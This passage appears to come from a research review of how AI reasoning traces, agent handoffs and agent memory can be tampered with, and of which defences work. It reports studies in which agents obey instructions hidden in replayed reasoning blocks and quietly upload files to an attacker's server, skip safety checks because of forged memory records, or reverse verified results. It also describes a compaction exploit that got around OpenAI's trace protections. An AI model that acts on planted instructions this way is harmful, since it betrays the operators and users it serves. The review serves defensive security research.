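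Every Claude model can still read reasoning blocks from Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models in those three families. Panfilov and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to extract Claude's traces, and it can still read Opus 4.8's blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues say that the providers stopped their attacks largely by tightening the validation of blocks, for example with a hash of session information. But an extraction attack can also fail because a classifier catches the request or the model refuses to transcribe the trace, and Anthropic lists improved classifiers among its defences. A tamperer doesn't need a transcript, only for the model to accept the block and treat its contents as true. Failed extraction is therefore weaker evidence that replay has been blocked than it first appears. For Google, the main evidence of a fix is the researchers' report, which doesn't describe Google's new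 check separately.

### OpenAI's fix and the compaction flaw

Johnson reports that OpenAI fixed the bug that let users take encrypted data from one conversation and decrypt it in another. But the security company Xint found a way around the new protection in August 2026. In *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, Becker (2026) explains that OpenAI's August measures only stopped a client from replaying a trace in a different model. They didn't cover compaction, which condenses a long conversation to save space.

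OpenAI's compaction service used the same model that had written the trace, so the trace passed the model check. The service then condensed the conversation into a new encrypted item that had no equivalent restriction, and older models such as GPT-4o accepted it. Information in the trace could therefore pass from one model to another.

Xint's attack also removed the original task from the conversation before compaction, and the service still accepted the trace. OpenAI had therefore not bound the trace to its preceding messages, at least in that service. The caller's instructions could also influence the condensed version's contents. Becker used this to extract reasoning, but a tamperer could also have used it to get a provider-encrypted item whose contents they had helped shape. For context binding to work, every service that decrypts a block and creates a new one has to carry the restrictions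 over to the new block.

OpenAI confirmed the flaw, paid Xint $6,000 and deployed a fix on October 23, 2026, without disclosing how it works.

By November, OpenAI was also binding traces to earlier messages. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises a company report published on November 20. If a user or agent edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed it. In OpenAI's internal test, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

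That fall can't be attributed to context binding alone, because OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement, and the two figures come from different models. Both figures measure how often an attacker could read a trace. Nobody has published a comparable rate for how often an attacker could still replay a trace to change a decision.

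### What happens when a check fails

A provider can respond to a failed check by refusing the request or by dropping the block and continuing. Anthropic normally returns an error if the earlier messages have changed, though developers can choose to have the affected blocks dropped instead. When a block comes from the wrong account or an incompatible model, the API drops it without returning an error. The response lists the dropped blocks, so developers can detect the omission if their software checks that list.

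Dropping the trace and returning an error both keep the planted conclusion out, but dropping the trace lets anyone who can edit an early message remove all the reasoning that followed it. Suppose the refund agent's trace noted that a parcel-tracking page looked suspicious, but its visible reply didn't mention this. If the customer then changes a word in the first message, the API drops the trace and the agent continues without that warning. An error would stop the conversation and draw attention to the change.

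Deleting the block has a similar effect. Anthropic lets developers leave blocks out and tells them to do so after removing secrets or injected text from a conversation. Context binding checks the blocks that arrive but doesn't require every block to come back.

### What context binding costs

Strict binding interferes with ordinary software that changes a conversation, for example by switching to a cheaper model, adding a tool or inserting a reminder into an earlier message. Anthropic asks developers to add to the conversation instead of rewriting it.

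If a conversation moves from Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the API leaves Fable's reasoning blocks out of the request because Opus can't read them. If the client keeps the blocks, they work again when the conversation returns to Fable 5.1. Anthropic doesn't charge for the omitted blocks, but without them Opus may repeat some of the reasoning. The same loss occurs when a model refuses a request and another takes over, because none of the permitted replacements can read the first model's trace.

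Compaction is harder because it replaces earlier messages with a summary. If the client writes the summary, the messages before the later blocks change, and those blocks fail verification. Anthropic considers this the most likely reason existing software will need changes. It offers compaction on its own servers, which can summarise older turns and keep the latest ones word for word. OpenAI also offers server-side compaction, and says a client can either carry the resulting item in its history or refer to the previous response by an identifier. Server-side compaction is convenient, but it makes developers more dependent on one provider's system.

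Strict checks can also reject genuine blocks. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) reported in January that requests were failing because of invalid signatures in reasoning blocks. Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between its own API and the Amazon and Google cloud platforms that also serve Claude. Even after the fix, blocks issued on one platform during an eight-hour period could still fail on another.

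Keeping the earlier messages unchanged does at least let the provider reuse more of the computation it has already done on them, which makes requests faster and cheaper.

### Alternatives to context binding

Panfilov and colleagues discuss several other defences. The most thorough is to keep the trace on the provider's servers and give the client a random identifier, so the client has no block to move. The provider still has to check that the identifier belongs to the account and conversation using it, or an attacker could replay it in place of the block. Server storage also costs the provider money and doesn't suit customers who want nothing retained.

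Encryption can also make conversations less portable. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that OpenAI wouldn't release encrypted traces for responses stored on its servers. This prevented the user from moving a conversation between projects or resuming it after 30 days.

Cross-model isolation means rejecting any block that a different model produced. It stops an attacker from using a weak model to decode a strong model's trace or to prepare a trace for a strong model. It does not stop an attacker from replaying a block to the same model that produced it. The refund customer could ask the shop's own model about the imaginary 90-day policy, then replay the resulting block.

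With revocation, the provider cancels particular blocks after noticing suspicious use, such as the same block appearing in many sessions. Honest users would rarely be aware of it. Anthropic's API already does something similar on several newer models, where it can leave out blocks from an account that is no longer in good standing. But revocation only works if the provider detects the abuse, and one carefully chosen replay against one shop might not look unusual.

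The provider can also discard each trace once the model has finished its turn. Later requests then contain no old reasoning to replay, but the model loses work it might need. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* cites an OpenAI test on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive reasoning tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens, when OpenAI kept its reasoning between turns and turned on automatic compaction. Because both settings changed together, the gain from keeping the reasoning alone may be smaller.

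### What a valid block doesn't prove

Even with full context binding, a valid block shows only that the model wrote the trace in that context, which may itself contain false information. If the parcel-tracking page falsely gives the delivery date as 12 days ago, the agent may copy that date into its trace, and the provider will encrypt and authenticate the mistake. The same happens when the model's trace repeats a conclusion from forged reasoning.

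A caller can also send a made-up conversation that contains no reasoning blocks, so Anthropic's check on preceding messages has nothing to reject. The conversation could include a visible message in which the agent has already confirmed the delivery date.

Encryption makes such problems harder to find because the operator can't search the trace for a copied falsehood or a strange instruction. Some providers supply summaries of the trace, but these aren't always reliable. Panfilov and colleagues compared one summary with the decoded trace of Claude Opus 4.8 on a competition problem. The summary described a methodical solution, but in the trace the model began by stating the answer from memory.

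A provider could protect a trace from tampering without hiding it. If it sent the trace in readable form with a tag that exposes any change, the operator could inspect the trace but not alter it undetected. O’Shei argues that users need this visibility because a trace often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older models, whose traces have less commercial value. For newer models, OpenAI and Anthropic justify secrecy partly on safety grounds, since a model distilled from their traces could gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

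## What happens when one model's trace is passed to another?

Encryption protects a trace on its way back to the model that wrote it. But agents also hand work to other agents, which often run on different models. In the refund example, one agent investigates the request overnight and another makes the payment in the morning. The payment agent doesn't receive the customer's messages or the parcel-tracking page, only what the first agent passed on. If someone has planted an error in that text, the payment agent lacks much of the evidence that could expose it.

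### Where handoffs occur

Handoffs differ in how much reasoning they carry and in how much the receiver can learn about its origin:

| Handoff | What the receiver gets | What it can know about the origin |
|---|---|---|
| Planner to executor | A plan, often without the reasoning behind it | The sender's role, as stated by the surrounding software |
| Solver to summariser | A result, sometimes with the working | Whether the result is correct, if a checkable proof comes with it |
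| Shared memory | Notes or records of earlier tasks | Often only that the text was in the store |
| Resumed session | The whole conversation, including readable or encrypted traces | For a valid encrypted block, that the provider's system issued it; for readable text, very little |
| Published agent run | The same material, from a stranger | The same, plus whatever the publisher says about it |

Messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication, according to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Agents often identify one another by the conversation and role descriptions, both of which an attacker can imitate. In such a system, a payment agent can't tell whether a refund agent or a clerk wrote "the manager has approved this".

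### Instructions hidden in reasoning blocks

Before providers tightened their checks on replayed blocks, Panfilov and colleagues twice passed a hidden instruction from one model to another. They told o4-mini to upload a backup to an outside server whenever it worked on PowerPoint files, and saved the encrypted block containing its reasoning about the instruction. They then inserted the block into a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol and asked for a script to add a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide but also uploaded the presentation to the attacker's server, although nothing in the visible conversation mentioned backups.

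The other demonstration used a long agent run from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents try to improve other models by training them further. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a thought that accepted an instruction to log its research methods and upload the log after each update. The researchers put the block containing that thought near the end of the run. When Claude Opus 4.7 resumed the run, it uploaded the log after every change. People have good reason to resume published runs like this one, since repeating the earlier work can be expensive.

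Panfilov and colleagues report that both proof-of-concept attacks worked but give no success rates, so we don't know how reliable they were. In each case, a weaker model accepted the instruction and a stronger one acted on it. The researchers did not test whether the stronger model would have accepted the instruction directly.

### Continuing another model's reasoning

A trace fragment without instructions can also influence the model that receives it. Panfilov and colleagues decoded Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on 30 expert-level questions and placed the first 1% of each trace at the start of Kimi K3's reasoning. One fragment was only four words long. Kimi K3 wrote the rest of each trace and the whole visible answer.

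The researchers gave Kimi K3 fragments of Opus's reasoning and measured how many short word sequences its answer shared with the opening of Opus's answer to the same question. They generated batches of up to 100 answers and scored the closest match in each batch. With the fragments, average overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.31 on science and mathematics questions and from 0.20 to 0.29 on the others. Overlap increased on 29 of the 30 questions. The same fragments had no significant effect on Inkling, a comparison model, and fragments of Inkling's reasoning had no significant effect on Kimi K3.

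This raised the question of whether Kimi K3 had learned from Claude's reasoning during training, but the researchers say their data can't establish that it did. The experiment measured style, not correctness or willingness to follow harmful requests. It shows that a model can be unusually sensitive to traces from one other model, which an attacker might be able to exploit.

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested more directly whether a model can work with reasoning it would not have written at that point. In one test of 15 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, they interrupted each model's trace with the start of its own reasoning about a different question. On questions that every model could solve alone, the models recovered 74.9% of the time in mathematics and 59.1% in coding. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 at mathematics without interference, recovered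 only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

In the other test, a stronger model supplied correct opening steps for problems that the receiver could rarely or never solve. No model solved more than 9.2% of the mathematics problems in the set common to all the models tested. The previous test used easy problems, so we can't compare the figures directly. Still, the correct steps helped these receivers much less than one might expect.

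*Reasoning Relay* (2025) reports that models are better at continuing a reasoning trace from their own family than one from another family. In one example, Gemma 3 1B took over after Llama 3.1 70B had written the first quarter of a solution. Accuracy was 36%, compared with 61% when Llama finished the solution itself. Much of that gap could come from Gemma's small size, so this example is weak evidence about family differences.

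### Altered messages and faulty agents

Most research on attacks between agents studies altered messages rather than altered reasoning traces. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker that intercepts the messages sent to one agent. The attacker, itself a language model, reads each message and writes a persuasive instruction to the victim. It can't change the other agents or the messages they send to each other.

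The team tested four ways of connecting agents, all running GPT-4o. In a chain, each of three agents passes its work to the next. In a tree, pairs of agents discuss the task and report to a parent, and the two parents then agree on an answer. In a complete network, all three agents can talk to one another. In a random network of four, the connections change with each task. The table gives attack success rates for systems built with AutoGen, a framework for multi-agent conversations:

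| Attacker's goal | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the answer to a biology question | 93% | 41% | 44% | 52% |
| Add an unwanted function to a program | 95% | 90% | 96% | 83% |
| Make the system refuse a biology question | 96% | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| Make the system refuse a programming task | 87% | 84% | 87% | 85% |

Discussion between agents protected the biology answers much better than it protected the programs. He and colleagues suggest that other agents accept an extra function more easily because the program still does its original job. In the complete network, the success rate for changing biology answers rose from 44% to 95% when the attacker intercepted messages to the third agent instead of the second. The third agent speaks last, so the others have less chance to correct it.

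The team also attacked two existing systems for writing software. MetaGPT, which works as a chain, produced the unwanted function in 76% to 100% of cases, depending on the victim and the task. In ChatDev, the attack worked 45% to 69% of the time when it intercepted messages to the agents playing the technology officer or the programmer, who take part in the coding, but never when it intercepted messages to the chief executive or the product officer. ChatDev specifies the goal and output of each phase, which limits what an early agent can introduce.

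Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured the effect of ordinary-looking mistakes instead of persuasive instructions. They tested six multi-agent systems running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. They made one agent faulty by rewriting its role description or by inserting errors into its messages, usually in a fifth of the lines.

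Performance fell by 23.7% in systems with a one-way chain, 10.5% in flat systems where agents talk as equals, and 5.5% in hierarchical ones. The paper attributes the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that compares several versions of the answer. But both hierarchical systems ran all four tasks, while one chain system and one flat system ran only programming, the task where errors reduced performance most. This may have widened the gap between the structures.

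Telling every agent to challenge the messages it received helped, as did adding an inspector to review and correct those messages. Together, the two remedies recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in two of the more vulnerable systems. Both this study and the interception study used models that are now old, so their ranking of structures is more likely to hold today than their exact rates.

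### Passing the reasoning along with the answer

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single handoff in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*. They gave a receiving model a question, the evidence needed to answer it, and another model's draft answer with its reasoning, and compared the receiver's answers with and without the draft. The five receivers included GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, and the tasks covered database queries, reading comprehension and questions that require combining information from several documents.

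The receivers could answer 2,667 items correctly from the evidence alone. Seeing the draft made them get 297 of these (11.1%) wrong, and the rate reached 32% for one combination of model and task. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined closely, the receiver had copied the draft's wrong answer.

The 11.1% figure understates the danger of a wrong draft, because the 2,667 items include many where the draft was right. On database queries, GPT-4o-mini received 92 wrong drafts. It answered 17 of those items correctly on its own, but got 11 of those 17 wrong after reading the draft.

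Gong and colleagues then tampered with the drafts by reversing the conclusion but keeping the step-by-step format and the citations of evidence. Reversing a correct conclusion lowered the receiver's accuracy in all 11 combinations of model and task tested. When they changed only the final answer and one sentence stating it, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine combinations. The conclusion can therefore mislead a receiver by itself, and supporting reasoning strengthens its effect.

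Several obvious precautions failed. Labeling the draft "unverified tool output" made no significant difference. Telling the receiver to put the evidence first did not solve the problem, and neither did letting it answer before it saw the draft. In their traces, receivers often cited the correct evidence and then adopted the wrong answer. Withholding every draft would remove the bad ones, but it would also lower accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points on items where the draft was right.

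A draft that reaches a wrong conclusion can also contain useful reasoning. Wrong drafts from Kimi K2.6 helped the receiver on 22 questions from one collection, and in 86% of these the correct answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning. Passing on the reasoning gives the receiver more information, but it also increases the amount of text an attacker could corrupt.

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, tracked an outside influence through chains of three agents built from GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent judged whether voters should recall a Taiwanese official, on a scale from −1 to +1, using the same official evidence. Only the first agent also saw ten social media comments, most of them favouring recall. The later agents therefore received reasoning that the comments had influenced, although this isn't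 trace tampering because the first agent wrote that reasoning itself.

The comments shifted the first agent's judgment by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, so the shift shrank by 54% over two handoffs. The later agents partly returned to the judgment each would have reached from the evidence alone.

Most of the remaining influence passed through the written reason. With the full message, the later agents' judgments averaged 0.097 above their evidence-only judgments. This gap fell to 0.067 when the sender passed on its reason without the numbers, and to 0.021 when it passed on only its numerical judgment and confidence. A written reason can state a conclusion in words, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the argument from that of the verdict. Auditors would struggle to find the source of the shift, because only 4.9% of the first agent's reasons repeated a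 claim from the comments.

These results seem to contradict the finding that chains are especially vulnerable, probably because Hsu and colleagues gave every agent the full official evidence, whereas agents in a software chain depend more on the previous agent's work. Political judgments also have no agreed correct answer, so the study measured how much influence remained rather than how many errors the agents caught.

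### Reasoning stored in memory

Memory is a handoff from an agent to its own later sessions, or to other agents that share the same store. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, describes the process with two equations:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here M_t is the memory after session *t*, and τ_t is the record of that session. The update process *U* selects what to store. When a user makes a request x_t, the retrieval process ρ searches the memory left by the previous session and returns the relevant text, c_t. The software adds this text to the request before the model starts to reason. A false tool result can therefore enter the record of one session, be stored in memory, and influence a session weeks later, when the original source is no longer visible.

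Some systems store reasoning on purpose. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) cites ReasoningBank, which treats a growing memory of reasoning as a way to make agents more capable. Attackers have found several ways to exploit such stores:

- In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker sends only ordinary queries. These contain a series of logical steps that lead the agent to write and store malicious reasoning itself.
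- *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants records of apparently successful tasks. The agent retrieves them when it meets a similar task and copies the approach.
- *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) assumes that the attacker can write to the memory. The attacker adds forged reasoning that records a safety check as already done, so the agent skips the check.

Forging a completed check is closest to editing a trace. A clerk could add a false record that the refund agent had already confirmed a customer's delivery dates with the courier. The agent would then have a reason to skip that step the next time, and the record would not need to mention a refund.

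Poisoned memories matter only if the agent retrieves and uses them. In tests of agents' actions, *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that agents retrieved them in 94% to 98% of tasks related to the poison but only 13% to 18% of unrelated tasks. Once retrieved for a related task, the memories affected the agent's actions 60% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89% with Gemini 3.1. The rate was between 79% and 83% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4, so the weakness affects models from several companies.

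A full attack succeeds less often, because the agent must store the poisoned memory and later retrieve it. When a separate memory manager handled retrieval, attacks on agents' actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, which stored the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. These figures cover poisoned memories in general, not only forged reasoning.

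Defences against prompt injection don't necessarily protect an agent's memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identified four channels through which text enters an agent's memory and found that existing defences did not cover attacks through them. Agents that stored and retrieved memories more readily were also easier to exploit, so making memory more useful can increase the risk of attack.

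### When a model reverses a correct result

A handoff can fail even when the result is correct and nobody has altered it. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026) studied systems in which a solver, a conventional program for logic problems, answers a question and a language model reports the answer to the user. A separate check confirmed every solver result. The attacker could only add a comment to the logical formula or a note beside the result.

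Without an attack, the models almost always reported the result correctly. With one, they told the user the opposite in 295 of 480 attempts, or 61%. The researchers then added a prompt warning the model that formulas and notes were untrusted and that the verified result had authority:

| Model | Reversed, no warning | Reversed, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 91% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 81% | 14% |
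| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 53% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28% | 1% |
| All five | 61% | 14% |

One of the most effective attacks, a note that contained no command, worked 71% of the time without the warning. An attacker who knew about the warning could write a note to counter it, and the better of two such notes raised the success rate from 14% to 43%.

In 57% of the reversals without a warning, the model restated the solver's result correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. Software that compares only the restated result with the original would miss these cases. A signature on the solver's result wouldn't help either, because the result was intact in all 295. Huang and Deng recommend that software, rather than the model, work out the final yes-or-no answer from the verified result. This eliminates the error, but only for questions whose answer follows mechanically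 from the result. They tested only small open-weight models, so the rates may not apply to larger ones.

### Do more receivers catch more errors?

Suppose someone plants a false delivery date in the refund agent's trace, and three more agents handle the case in turn. Each catches this kind of error 60% of the time when tested alone. If their failures are independent, the error gets past all three in 6.4% of runs:

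(1 − 0.6)³ = 0.4³ = 0.064

If the agents share the same blind spot, any error the first one misses also gets past the others, so the error survives in 40% of runs no matter how many agents are added. Testing each agent separately can't show whether they share a blind spot, because each scores 60% either way.

Most real systems probably fall between the two. Let *b* be the share of errors that no receiver can catch, and *d* the probability that a receiver catches any other error. The share that survives *n* receivers is

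b + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ

The table keeps each agent's own success rate at 60% and changes only the size of the shared blind spot:

| Errors that no receiver can catch | Survive 1 receiver | Survive 3 receivers | Survive 10 receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 6.4% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 40% | 21% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Survival never falls below *b*, no matter how many receivers there are. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) calls the corresponding limit on reliability a blind-spot ceiling, and argues that models from the same family or with similar training are likely to share blind spots.

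The 60% is illustrative, but it is not far from some measured rates. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. *TeamBench* (2026) gives agents separate planning, execution and checking roles. Its checkers had a false-accept rate of 49.4% when they gave a verdict.

Evidence suggests that models share blind spots rather than erring independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The comparison measures whether models fail in the same way, not how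 often they fail on the same question.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives more direct evidence about whether models fail on the same questions. On its test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would be right about 95% of the time. The actual vote did worse than that, even though at least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions.

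Using different models can still help. Hsu and colleagues found that a receiver repeated the previous agent's judgment 76% of the time when both ran on the same model, and 53% when they ran on different ones. Repeating a judgment isn't always a mistake, so these figures don't directly measure how often the receiver misses errors.

The calculation also assumes that every receiver has the same chance of catching the error. But *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that, in a chain of agents writing financial analysis, the probability that an error escaped detection rose from 24.6% at the first handoff to 89.3% at a later one, as agents turned checkable figures into confident prose. A check at the end of the chain reduced the share of surviving errors only from 60.7% to 58.4%.

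Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence if they all rely on the same source. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) cites a proof that someone who sees only the agents' reports can't distinguish independent confirmation from copies of one original claim. Three agents that read the same false delivery date may all approve the refund because of it.

For planted errors, 6.4% therefore looks too optimistic, while 40% is the worst case for receivers that each catch 60%. None of these studies planted the same error in a trace and counted how often several receivers all missed it, which is the figure needed for the calculation. In the refund case, a payment agent that looks up the delivery date itself would be a more independent check than two more agents reading the same note. But results from Gong and colleagues suggest that even this agent might find the right date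 and still follow the note.

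## Can a model tell that its reasoning was changed?

If the refund agent noticed that someone had changed the delivery date in its trace, it could look up the order again or alert the shop. Researchers call this ability prefill awareness, meaning that a model can tell its own earlier output from text that someone else inserted or edited. They measure both detection, which is whether the agent correctly reports the tampering, and resistance, which is whether it returns to its normal decision and refers the request to the manager. An agent can detect the change and still pay the refund, or refuse the refund without suspecting anything.

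Early results were discouraging. Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues titled their 2025 post *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering*. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues, March 2026) described the ability as shallow and inconsistent across models and datasets. The same team then contributed to a much larger study, *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, June 2026).

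### How to measure detection and resistance

A model that refuses to continue a harmful trace may have noticed that someone else wrote it, or it may object to the content. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 of these questions and reworded each seven times. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. If a model that always chooses indie games switches to blockbusters after reading planted text, the text is probably the reason.

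The researchers planted text in one of three places:

- **The trace:** a passage of reasoning that leaned towards one option and stopped mid-sentence, so that the model had to continue it.
- **The answer:** about 25 words of an answer, also cut off mid-sentence.
- **An earlier turn:** a complete answer the model never gave, after which the user asked for a final choice.

In the main tests, the model had written the planted text itself, on request. Some passages argued for its usual choice and others against it. After the model responded, the researchers asked whether anyone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. The researchers counted the model as resisting when its final choice did not follow the planted text.

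To test Claude, the researchers switched off its own reasoning and put an imitation thinking section in the visible answer, as Brůna and colleagues did. The test therefore didn't use Claude's real reasoning trace.

### What did Claude Opus 4.5 notice?

When the planted trace argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 67.6% and a resistance rate of 48.6%. It raised no false alarms on its own untouched text. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to tampered and untampered cases:

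balanced accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)

With no false alarms, a balanced accuracy of 0.676 means a detection rate of 2 × 0.676 − 1, or about 35%, so Opus missed nearly two-thirds of the altered traces. A model that always answered "me" would miss all of them and still score 50%.

Opus also detected about 35% of planted answers, but only 9% of planted earlier turns. The 9% figure matters most for current Claude models, which reject prefills but still let callers write earlier turns.

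Results for the other seven models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of altered traces, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none. These comparisons are rough because each model had its own set of stable preferences.

The wording of the question made a large difference. Opus detected 95% of altered traces under the strongest questioning, which let it reason before answering. Wang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate with that figure, but their appendix gives a balanced accuracy of 96% for the same question on opposing traces. Together, the two figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 3%, or between 1.5% and 4.5% allowing for rounding. A plainer question about only whether the model had written every word produced lower accuracy than the standard one.

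The 95% figure may not hold for real traces. When Opus explained why it suspected an altered trace, it cited an odd structure 97% of the time, mainly the visible thinking tag, which it rarely writes for casual questions. A change to a hidden trace wouldn't leave that clue. But the tag can't be the whole explanation, because the untampered responses printed for comparison also contain visible thinking sections, and Opus seldom flagged its own text.

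Warning Opus at the start of the conversation that some of its text might be planted also raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. But in the earlier-turn test, the warned model retracted 12% of its unaltered answers, up from 1% without the warning.

### Why detection and resistance come apart

The table shows how often Opus 4.5 did each when the planted trace opposed its preference. Wang and colleagues report the 11% and the 25%, and the other two figures follow from the overall rates:

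| | Followed the planted choice | Resisted it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported tampering | 11% | 24% |
| Did not report tampering | 40% | 25% |

Opus resisted about two-thirds of the traces it flagged and more than a third of those it didn't. Across all the models and tests, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

Even when a model both detects tampering and resists it, the detection may not have caused the resistance, because the researchers asked about tampering only after the model had answered. In one case, the planted trace leaned towards saltwater, but Opus answered "freshwater". It then cited the contradiction between the trace and its answer as evidence of tampering, though that contradiction existed only because it had resisted the trace.

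To find out what drives detection and resistance, the researchers varied the style and the argument of the planted text separately. When other models rephrased the text without changing its position, the odds that Opus would detect it rose more than fourfold, enough to raise a detection rate of 35% to about 70%, but resistance changed little. Reversing the argument, so that it opposed Opus's preference instead of supporting it, raised the odds of resistance about 32-fold but less than doubled the odds of detection.

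A style mismatch therefore mainly helps Opus notice planted text, while a preference mismatch mainly helps it return to its usual answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also sensitive to style. Gemini 3 Flash was not, but it detected more tampering when the text opposed its preference.

When Opus resisted the altered reasoning, it often began with a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection". These phrases resemble the expressions of doubt that von Recum and colleagues identify as a central means of recovery. In other cases, Opus gave its usual answer without comment.

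Neither cue protects the refund agent much. The agent has no usual answer about when the camera arrived, so it has nothing to return to. Opus was easier to sway on questions where its preferences were less consistent, and it was no better at noticing the tampering there. Replacing "70 days" with "12 days" also barely changes the trace's style. Wang and colleagues planted whole passages, which give a model far more to notice than a single altered number.

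An attacker can also copy the model's style. When the researchers supplied five of the model's ordinary responses to imitate, Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for traces and from 35% to zero for answers. Sonnet 4.5's fell from 89% to 4% for traces. Resistance fell less than detection did. Anyone with an account can collect a model's visible answers, but encryption makes its real traces harder to get, which may make convincing forgeries harder to write.

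Some models missed even absurd changes of style. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the planted text in the dialect of a 17th-century pirate, Opus 4.5 detected 93% of it, but DeepSeek V3 accepted all 2,076 rewritten passages as its own.

### Recognising tampering or objecting to the content?

Wang and colleagues repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and about statements such as a wish for more power. Opus's resistance to altered traces rose from 49% to 87%, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. It tended to blame the question or to treat the planted view as its own mistake. When a planted answer called it immoral to wake a niece for school, Opus reversed the verdict and said its first response had been "overthinking it".

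A model can firmly reject planted text while still attributing that text to itself. Brůna and colleagues linked the low success rate of attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 to prefill awareness, but a low rate alone can't show that the model detected the planted text.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, examined the same problem with output prefixes and harmful requests. They made ten open-weight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, begin their answers with a prefix chosen to draw out a harmful response, then asked each one, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" When the prefix had changed whether the model refused, the models called an average of 25.3% of the responses intentional.

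That figure needs a comparison, because a model that disowned everything would score 0%. Nguyen and colleagues subtract it from the rate at which the model claims its untampered responses:

recognition gap = P(claims response | no prefix) − P(claims response | prefix)

Qwen3-14B had the largest gap, at 74 percentage points, though it still claimed 13% of the responses that began with a planted prefix. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

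When the models disowned a response, they mostly cited safety or their duty to refuse. To test whether refusal explained the apparent recognition, the researchers edited the weights of six models to remove the "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The recognition gap fell to almost zero. Removing a random direction often reduced the gap too, so refusal may not be the only mechanism. Still, much of what looked like recognition seems to have been a judgment that the content was unacceptable, which a false delivery date would not trigger.

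The models' answers also depended on what the question implied. When Nguyen and colleagues asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", the three larger Qwen3 models almost always answered no, with or without a planted prefix. Training improved answers to the first question but not to this one. It also made most of the models easier to attack with a prefix.

### Do models report tampering without being asked?

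In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations with text from another source. They asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had inserted the turn. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o scored 0.43, so it tended to rate genuine turns as more likely to have been inserted than the turns that actually were.

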